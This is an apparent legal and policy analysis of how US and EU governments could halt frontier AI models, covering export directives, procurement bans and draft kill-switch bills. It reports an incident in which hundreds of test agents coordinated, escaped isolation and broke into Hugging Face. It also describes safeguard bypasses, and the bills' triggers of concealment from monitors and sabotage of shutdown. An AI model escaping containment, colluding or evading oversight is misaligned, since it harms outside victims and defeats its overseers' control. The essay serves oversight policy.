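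On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would take the case. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts under FASCSA, while Lin's injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider bans.

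### The export-control directive of 12 June

In the Pentagon dispute, the government wanted fewer restrictions on a model, but three and a half months later it acted because it thought a model's restrictions were too weak.

Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and strong in biology and chemistry. It released the model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies under a programme run with the government. Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, had classifiers that screened requests and sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

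On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

Export law applies to people inside the United States because it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country. The law could therefore cover a Brazilian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office but might not cover an American customer in Brazil. An internet address may show a customer's location but not their citizenship. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

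The order was poorly matched to the danger. The government justified it by citing a demonstrated method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, but that method would have worked just as well for an American. If Anthropic had kept copies of its customers' passports, it could have complied by cutting off foreigners and leaving the model open to any American who knew the method. The order stopped all access to the model only because the company lacked those records.

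The government never published the directive, named the legal provision behind it, or disclosed a specific national-security finding, so outsiders cannot check whether export law covered the case. The Commerce Department has traditionally distinguished between giving a foreigner a copy of a program and letting the foreigner use it over the internet, as Fable's customers did. A lawsuit would also have been difficult, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the export statute, but the second argument is hard to make when the government has not named the provision it used.

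Anthropic complied but objected publicly. It said that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models offered comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making these claims, and Perez's account does not include a government reply. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

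The government loosened the restrictions in stages from late June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, regained access on 30 June and made Fable available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. It was sensible to end the stop once the company had fixed the fault that prompted it. But no published rule required the government to do so, and a less cooperative official could have asked for something else.

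### The delay of GPT-5.6

In late June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI delayed its model GPT-5.6 under protest at the request of the government, which cited cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI released the model around 9 July, about two weeks after the Guardian first reported the request.

The government issued no order. It relied on voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined similar arrangements by May 2026. The agreements let government scientists test models early, but they do not require companies to wait for permission.

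A request has advantages over an order. The government can make it the same day, the company can explain what a delay would disrupt, and the two sides can agree on a partial release. But a request leaves nothing to appeal, and no official has to state what danger was found, how long the delay should last or what would end it. It is also unclear how voluntary OpenAI's delay was, because the government had just taken its main rival's newest models off the market.

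American law does limit such pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress speech. To use that rule, OpenAI would have had to prove that the request contained a threat and persuade a court that releasing a model is a form of speech. Few companies would sue over two weeks, particularly when the government buys their products.

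The method also depends on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI complained and then waited. A company close to bankruptcy, or one determined to release its model first, could ignore the request without breaking any law.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face began in a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and got out onto the open internet. About 700 of them took part in the break-in. Hugging Face's security team and automated agents detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test.

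A stop order would have been of little use during the attack, because for several days nobody who could have issued one knew that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI was also still testing the agents, so a law that let officials withdraw only models on the market would not have covered them. The monitoring duty that OpenAI later asked California to adopt might have helped earlier, along with a duty to be able to end a test quickly.

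The early information was also wrong. In July, OpenAI described a single system that had strayed in pursuit of its test objective. On 26 August, the company published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. Together, these showed that hundreds of agents had acted jointly. An official who had acted on the July account might have ordered OpenAI to shut down only one agent.

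Once OpenAI knew the source, around 20 July, an agency order could still have helped by requiring the company to suspend similar tests until it had found the weakness, or by telling other developers to check theirs. No federal AI statute provided for either, so California's attorney general had to proceed under general state law.

### What Executive Order 14409 authorises

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, about a week before the June directive. The order acknowledges the risks of frontier models and agents but does not specify who may order a developer to halt a model or agent.

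Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. An agency therefore cannot use section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it keeps any powers it holds under other laws. The Commerce Department could issue its export-control directive without contradicting the order, though it could not rely on the order as the directive's legal basis.

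Section 4 directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under existing laws against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Prosecution comes after the damage, and it is better suited to a criminal who uses a model to attack a bank than to the Hugging Face attack. The main hacking offences require intent or knowledge, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI had meant the agents to break in.

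The order could not have provided much more, because a president can tell agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them but cannot create new powers over private companies by signing an order.

### Could a president halt a model without a statute?

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that soldiers needed the steel, and he claimed authority under his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power.

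Courts now mostly use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has been silent, that power is uncertain and depends largely on the circumstances. It is weakest when the president acts against what Congress wants, because the president can then rely only on powers that the Constitution gives exclusively to the president.

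Suppose testers discover that a public model can take over hospital networks, and the president orders the developer to switch it off. A court would first ask whether a statute authorised the order. The government would say that the June directive passes this test because Congress gave the executive broad power over exports. The dispute would then be over whether using a hosted model counts as an export, and whether the export statute allows an order that in practice shuts out Americans too. If the answer to either question were no, the directive would lose much of its legal support.

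If no statute applied, the court would ask what Congress had wanted. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026) argued a month before the directive that the president has no legal basis for making developers submit models for vetting before release. He noted that Congress had held dozens of hearings on AI since 2022 and chosen not to act, and he quoted Jackson's passage on presidents who defy Congress. His conclusion is probably right, but he moves too quickly from congressional inaction to presidential defiance. In 1947 Congress rejected a government power to seize plants in labour disputes and chose another procedure, but when Frazier wrote, it had not voted down a power to halt AI models. Its silence fits Jackson's middle category better than the one in which presidential power is weakest.

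The president would still need some constitutional power of his own. His argument would be strongest if a foreign state were using the model against the hospitals at that moment, because presidents may repel sudden attacks. A court might well tolerate an order lasting hours or a few days then. An order to keep a model off the market for weeks because someone might misuse it looks more like regulating an industry, which the Supreme Court left to Congress in 1952, even during the Korean War.

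*Youngstown* offers less protection when the government is a customer. Anthropic invoked the case against Trump's order to federal agencies, but Judge Lin rejected that claim, though she ruled for the company on most others. She held that Anthropic's passing mentions of Congress's control of spending and several procurement statutes were not enough to show that the president had exceeded any background power to direct the agencies. The GPT-5.6 request is also hard to challenge under *Youngstown*, because OpenAI agreed to the delay and the president did not order it.

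### Were the powers missing or misused?

Officials may have improvised because Congress had given them no suitable law. The June directive is the strongest evidence for this reading. Officials feared that users could defeat Fable's safeguards, but they had no law on unsafe models and relied instead on one concerning foreigners. Perez says there is no federal regime for stopping AI and argues for building one. Frazier, who is wary of heavy regulation, similarly wants Congress to create any mandatory vetting process by statute, with sunsets and regular reviews so that it does not outlast the evidence for it.

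The other reading is that existing powers were adequate and officials abused them. It fits the Pentagon dispute better, because the Pentagon could have solved its stated problem by ending a contract. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, made a related complaint to the D.C. Circuit in support of Anthropic's request for a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes them as saying that "the designation decision came first, with rationales supplied after the fact". Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, and Michael's memorandum is dated 2 March.

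The June directive supports this reading only weakly. The government got a model withdrawn quickly, and the model returned once the company had fixed the fault, but this worked because the company chose to comply. A developer that went to court instead might have won, so the power is not clearly adequate.

The administration and its supporters reject both readings and say that the government had the powers it needed and used them properly. After the September ruling, Michael wrote that soldiers would sleep better knowing that no company could insert its opinions "in the chain of command". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the argument more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the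 military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel largely accepted this point. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, but it does not explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The government's lawyers did not try to defend that part of Hegseth's announcement.

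The Pentagon dispute is also a reason to expect less from a new statute. Section 3252 already contained safeguards that drafters of an AI law would want, including written findings, a search for milder measures and notice to Congress. Hegseth's department conceded procedural errors but kept its designation, because a second statute with a looser definition covered the same supplier. A law on stop orders could fail in the same way if officials could still use export controls or procurement rules whenever they found its trigger inconvenient. Congress would have to decide whether an order issued without the required steps is void, and whether officials could act only under the new law, a central issue in the bills that followed.

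## How would the American bills let government halt a model?

Three texts that circulated in Congress in 2026 would each let the federal government halt a frontier model on safety grounds. The Secretary of Commerce would decide under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security under the AI Kill Switch Act, and a federal judge under the AEGIS Act, a draft by Anthropic.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from training a model until they could fully shut it down. A version quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* also required a company's safety protocol to describe when the company would carry out a "full shutdown". The attorney general could have sued a company that broke the law, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly.

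In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, announced a much stronger model bill. It would have created a federal agency to oversee advanced AI and given the government emergency powers over it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the bill in *RTFB*, a post on his blog thezvi.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's usual thresholds apply (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage), and the model must contribute in one of these ways:

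- by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it appears. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Under a literal reading, a risk that exists today would qualify even if the disaster were two years away. The ordinary meaning of "imminent" suggests that the harm itself must be close. A court would have to choose between these readings unless Congress specified how close the harm must be.

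The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to fix the fault and to be heard. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can act immediately but must explain the urgency in writing. The order takes effect on delivery. It must describe the danger and the restrictions, state what would end the restrictions, and identify any repair that would remove the danger.

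Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2028. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it requests one that day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. At the hearing, the developer can see the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence", a phrase the bill does not define, supports it. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer.

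The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order by then, with a full written finding. A final order issued on 15 April would lapse on 14 July, after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary can't repeat a lapsed provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

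The developer can apply at any stage to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order once the stated conditions are met or the danger has passed. These provisions would have mattered in June 2026, when no published rule specified what Anthropic had to do to get its models back.

Apart from certain constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. In the example, the developer might have to wait until 15 April to sue. The Secretary of Commerce could also keep the model off the market for six weeks and then let the provisional order lapse, in which case the bill would give the developer no way to have a judge decide whether the evidence had justified the order.

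The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, judges usually uphold an official's decision if it was reasonable, even if they would have decided differently. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

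The Secretary could order a whole model shut down or block only one category of questions, one group of users or one means of access. Section 8 also covers development and internal use, so the Secretary could stop a test on an unreleased model. An order extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. If the developer had already published the weights, a stranger could keep running a downloaded copy.

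### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is a US House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Its basic duty resembles the one in SB 1047. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

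The bill covers AI systems whose training and development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary would review these definitions every year and could bring in smaller companies, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds.

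The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the system
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
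- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires harm. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a small malfunction should not justify a complete shutdown. When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability or switching users to an earlier version. That last option would help a hospital that relies on the model for scheduling.

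The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order remains in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days. It could file on the first day, far sooner than the FRONTIER Act might allow.

The Kill Switch text sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. If a company fixed the fault in the third month, the deadlines for both reconsideration and the court petition would have passed. It could ask the Secretary to withdraw the order, but the bill would not require the Secretary to answer. The company could try suing over a refusal under general administrative law, but it shouldn't have to sue to show that it has fixed the problem.

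### Anthropic's AEGIS draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company had already shown it to congressional offices. The draft's casualty and damage thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

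Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge of the federal district court in Washington to issue a stop order, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Independent evaluators would examine the largest developers and their models, and would have to report any imminent danger to the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. After such a report, the department would still have to make its own case to the judge.

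Under the AEGIS draft, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). If two respected biologists disagreed about whether a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, the judge would have to decide which of them was right. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could reasonably believe the more worried biologist, and a court would probably uphold the order.

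### The three texts compared

In the AEGIS column, "not reported" means that press accounts of the leaked draft do not cover the point.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A listed incident that has already occurred | Foreseeable and imminent risk at the same thresholds, from three listed causes |
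| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Notice beforehand | Required unless the danger is too close | Not required | Department must first petition the court |
| Written findings | Preliminary basis in a provisional order, full finding in a final one | None owed to the company | Detailed case in the petition |
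| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No expiry | Not reported |
| Burden of proof | On the Secretary at the hearing | Not stated | On the department |
| Route to court | District court, after a final order | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | A court issues the order |
| Does an appeal pause the order? | Only if the court says so | Reconsideration does not; no rule for the court petition | Not reported |
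| Maximum penalty for defiance | $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day | Contempt of court; other penalties not reported |
| Reports to Congress | Within three days of an order, and twice a year | After an order, with no deadline | Not reported |
| Exclusive federal route? | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | No | Yes |

### A model escapes from a test

Suppose a developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The model gets onto the internet, breaks into a software company and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $3 million. The July intrusion into Hugging Face began similarly.

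The Secretary could act on the test under the FRONTIER Act because section 8 covers development and internal use. The damage is far below $1 billion, but the Secretary would have to judge what the model might do next. An order would be easy to defend if the model was still outside the developer's control and the software company supplied hospitals. It would be much harder to defend if the developer had already stopped the model and closed the gap. If there was still a risk of mass harm, the Secretary might then order only that similar tests stay off the internet until someone had checked the repair.

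The Kill Switch Act seems written for escapes, but its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means provoking a system in order to find its faults. The exclusion makes sense for an ordinary test, because otherwise a tester who got a model to hide something from its monitors would create a reportable incident.

The government would argue that the exclusion ended when the model escaped. Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, and the software company's computers were never part of one. The developer could reply that "other structured testing" does not have to be controlled and that the test was still running when the break-in happened.

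The developer might also deny losing control of the model, because loss of control requires the model to pursue a goal that nobody intended. If the model broke in to get a better score on its hacking test, it arguably pursued the intended goal by forbidden means. The government could answer that nobody intended the model to attack an outside company, and that the bill's examples of lost control include subverting a monitoring mechanism.

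The government's reading is more convincing, since the exclusion protects experiments and the software company never agreed to take part in one. But the developer would have a serious argument when an official needed a quick answer. If the Secretary lost that argument, the developer would not owe even the bill's 15-day incident report. A further clause could settle the point by ending the exclusion whenever a system reaches a computer outside the test. The bill should also say clearly that it covers unreleased models, because it applies only once the developer offers "such technology" to others.

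Under the AEGIS draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that the escaped model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused deaths or damage on that scale. The department could still obtain an order, because the test concerns future harm, but it would have no comparable disaster to cite. Hashim says the draft also has separate provisions on containment failures, which might work better in a case like this.

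### A model helps a user make a virus

Suppose a company's monitors notice that a customer has bypassed a public model's safeguards and is receiving workable instructions for making a deadly virus, but has not made anything yet. The company can close the account within minutes and call the police. A stop order becomes important if the company refuses to act, or if anyone who learns the same trick could also bypass the safeguards.

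The case fits section 8 of the FRONTIER Act well, provided the virus could plausibly kill more than 50 people. The company's best defence would be that the instructions were already public, since the bill excludes information available in substantially similar form elsewhere. If that failed, the Secretary could immediately issue a provisional order to block questions about dangerous viruses but leave the rest of the model available.

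The Kill Switch Act fits this case badly because nobody has died and the dangerous goal is the user's, not the model's. Under the bill's wording, an official could argue that the model escaped control when it disobeyed, in a high-stakes situation, its developer's instruction to refuse such questions. But then every successful trick of this kind would count as a loss of control.

The bill is also inconsistent on this point. It requires a company to be able to suspend an account that the Secretary has identified as posing a risk of a covered incident or a violation of law, which would include the account of the customer with the virus. But the Secretary's emergency power applies only after a covered incident has occurred, so the Secretary might have no power to make the company suspend his account.

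The AEGIS draft's reported list of causes includes biological weapons, so the department could ask a judge for an order. Its success would depend on how quickly the judge could examine the evidence. If the customer were making nerve gas instead, the department would have more difficulty getting an order, because the list does not include chemical weapons, although the FRONTIER Act's list does.

### What five days of defiance would cost

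Suppose the company receives a valid order to block questions about viruses and ignores it for five days. The maximum civil penalties would be:

- FRONTIER Act: 5 × $10 million = $50 million
- AI Kill Switch Act: 5 × $20 million = $100 million

A $100 million fine would take a fifth of a company's yearly revenue from the system if the company had just reached the Kill Switch Act's $500 million revenue threshold. A company earning $10 billion a year would lose only 1 percent, and might willingly pay that to keep its main product on sale during a launch. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to hold a hearing before imposing the fine.

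The FRONTIER Act has smaller civil fines, but anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to do so, can face up to 10 years in prison. Prison may deter an executive who would risk $50 million of the company's money. The Attorney General can also ask a court to enforce the order without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

Under the AEGIS draft, the order would come from a judge, so a company that ignored it would be in contempt of court.

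### Who should hold the switch?

Critics of the AEGIS draft object mainly that it makes a dangerous model too hard to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, as saying the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim reports that Calvin's most specific complaint is that the judge must consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available.

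The draft seems to let a judge find an imminent risk of mass casualties and still refuse an order because of the disruption it would cause. The judge would already have considered the harm from a possible attack when finding that risk, but should also have clear instructions to weigh it against the certain disruption to millions of users when deciding whether to issue the order. These instructions would take a single clause.

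Calvin also argues that the draft would probably make it harder than it is under existing law to get a court order blocking or restricting a frontier model. This is plausible for the states. Hashim reports that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds, which could remove a remedy that a state attorney general might seek today. The effect on federal powers is more mixed, because the Commerce Department would gain explicit power to seek a court order over an unsafe model, while other agencies would lose any powers they could now use for that purpose.

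The strongest defence of the draft is distrust of the executive. In comments reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable", although weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought weakening the emergency power might make sense if Congress did not trust a president to use it responsibly, because a president hostile to one AI company could easily abuse it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in February gives that concern some support.

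Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, with only partial safeguards. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official, and the president can normally dismiss the Secretary. A suspension could last as long as the one that took Fable offline and still end before any court could examine the evidence. But the Secretary would have to give the company a written basis for the order, state the conditions for lifting it, and send Congress a copy within three days. The company would therefore have much more information than Anthropic had in June.

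Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic's policy team put its business interests and fear of political attack ahead of safety. The company does have an interest in being hard to shut down. It has also experienced the kind of executive action its draft would prevent, so its motives do not show whether a judge should decide.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block models with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", backed by an independent evaluator's assessment (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). This aim is broader than the reported trigger, because a model could have dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards for months before anyone could show that mass harm was imminent. If Anthropic wants courts to act at that earlier stage, the draft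 needs a different trigger.

Congress could combine the two approaches. The Secretary could issue an immediate order, as under the FRONTIER Act, but the order would lapse after a week unless a judge independently confirmed that the danger existed. The government could then halt a model that was helping someone make a virus without waiting for a court, and the company would not have to wait six weeks for a judge.

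The Kill Switch Act's trigger can be too easy to meet, whereas the AEGIS draft's can be too hard. For example, a trading system that hid a harmless shortcut from its monitors would cause a covered incident. The Secretary's response must still be proportionate, hidden behaviour may be an early sign of something worse, and a past incident is usually easier to prove than a prediction. These are good reasons to let the Secretary investigate or require a repair, but they do not justify a suspension without an end date. Congress could fix this by adding the FRONTIER Act's rules on when orders expire and how they are lifted.

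### Is the danger threshold too high?

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) makes a different criticism of the AEGIS draft. The government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people or cause less than $1 billion in damage. Nor could it block a model because criminals were using it for fraud.

A high threshold for an emergency power can be defended because less serious dangers leave more time for ordinary enforcement. A regulator can sue over fraud, and a court can order a company to keep the promises in its safety framework. This defence works better for the FRONTIER Act than for the AEGIS draft. If experts expected a model to cause about 40 deaths through faulty instructions to chemical plants, Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would not apply. Its ban on using other federal powers would not apply either,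 so an agency with suitable authority under another law could still act. Under the AEGIS draft as reported, the Commerce Department could not meet the threshold, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

The number of expected deaths is also hard to estimate. An official may have good evidence that a model helps people make a pathogen but little idea whether an attack would kill 5 people or 5,000. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring only a foreseeable and material risk of crossing the threshold. But a company will still have a strong incentive to dispute the number. A trigger that named the dangerous capability, such as substantial help in making a transmissible pathogen, would be easier to apply to the evidence testers usually have.

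### Exclusivity clauses

To keep officials from turning to older laws, the FRONTIER Act makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to suspend, restrict or place conditions on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law can authorise such an action unless it expressly refers to section 8. An action that breaks this rule is unenforceable, and the developer can sue.

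The clause would also weaken a president's claim to be able to issue an order without any statute, because the order would then fall into the weakest category of Justice Jackson's test in *Youngstown*.

The clause has a gap because it depends on the government's reason for acting. Suppose the Commerce Department again used export controls to keep foreigners away from a model that could find software vulnerabilities. The department could say it was concerned about foreign access to controlled technology, or that the risk was serious but not imminent. Section 8 would then not apply. The developer could answer that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason, which is enough under the clause, but it would have to prove this, which would be difficult if the government again kept its directive secret.

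The uncertain meaning of "imminent" also affects this clause. If the risk only has to exist today, section 8 gives the Secretary a wide power but prevents other officials from acting in many cases. If the harm must be close, the Secretary's power is narrower and export controls remain available in more cases. A government that failed to meet the trigger could therefore be freer to use the older law, which has fewer safeguards.

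Congress could close the gap by requiring any order based on what a model might do to the public to go through section 8, even when the danger is imminent. It would need an exception for exports, such as a company sending its weights to a foreign military, but the exception would have to be limited to transfers abroad. Otherwise, officials could again use a rule about foreigners to withdraw a model from Americans.

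Officials may also skip steps that the law requires, as the Pentagon did before it excluded Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, improper actions are "unenforceable", which gives developers a better argument when this happens. But the bill prevents courts from reviewing provisional orders early. If the Secretary issued one without the required explanation of its urgency, the developer would probably have to wait for a final order before a judge could consider the omission. Congress could let courts immediately review whether the Secretary had followed the required steps, even if disputes about the evidence had to wait.

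The Kill Switch Act has no exclusivity clause, so it would add the Secretary of Homeland Security's power to the government's existing ones. If the Secretary found the bill's trigger too restrictive, the Commerce Department could still try export controls. The AEGIS draft has the broadest restriction, because only the Commerce Department can seek a suspension and a judge must approve it. The draft's short list of dangers makes that restriction risky, as the nerve-gas example shows. A broader exclusivity clause rules out more alternatives, so the power it protects needs to cover more dangers.

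### Where the bills stand

Four more members from both parties joined Obernolte and Trahan as cosponsors of the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan was reworking the bill in November. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act will each lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Anthropic's draft had no sponsor when it leaked. On 20 October, Stanciuc reported that the company would rewrite the draft's language on preempting state laws, which Cimino had admitted was "not precise enough". He said the new version would make clearer that states could regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described the text as an early, private draft.

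Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have worked on a separate bill. In September, Semafor described it as the only AI safety bill with a real chance before 2027 and said the senators might introduce it within days. Thune leads the Senate's Republican majority, which gives him considerable control over what reaches a vote. Cruz said the bill would address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that the senators had drafted a text by mid-October. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relayed a report from Punchbowl, whose sources said disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold.

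## How do laws outside the United States handle urgent stops?

Congress had passed none of these bills by late November 2026, but the European Commission can already take a frontier model off the market without declaring an emergency. It has held this power since 2 August 2026, the start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The British government has rejected a dedicated AI kill switch, though it could use a general emergency statute. South Korea and China could stop an AI service under broader laws that were not written specifically for frontier models.

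### The European Commission's powers

National regulators enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. The Act gives the Commission three powers of increasing severity.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand the documents that a developer must keep about its model, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

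The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission can then ask a developer to do:

- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping proper documentation
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

The Act calls these "requests", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores one. At the Act's 3 percent maximum, a company with a worldwide yearly turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Unlike the maximum under the American bills, this one would not rise with each day of noncompliance, but the Commission must consider how long a breach lasted when it sets the fine.

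The Commission needs an evaluation before it can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk, but not before it demands a withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this lets the Commission remove a model on less evidence than it needs to demand a better filter. A court would probably not allow that, because a withdrawal must still be proportionate. But the wording lets the Commission act before a full evaluation when the danger is already clear.

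The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting a measure. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case, according to the text reproduced on ai-act-law.eu.

### One European case, slow and fast

Suppose a company sells a model in Europe, and on 1 March 2027 the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, warns that the model helps users break into hospital networks. On 3 March the AI Office asks the company for its test records within two weeks. The records arrive on 17 March but don't show whether the warning is correct. The AI Office then consults the member states' representatives and obtains access to the model. Experts test it for the office from 19 March to 9 April and confirm the warning.

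On 12 April the Commission tells the company that it intends to order a withdrawal. Article 94 of the AI Act applies the procedural rights in the EU's general product-safety rules, which give a company at least ten working days to respond. That period ends on 26 April, and the Commission issues its decision the next day, just over eight weeks after the warning.

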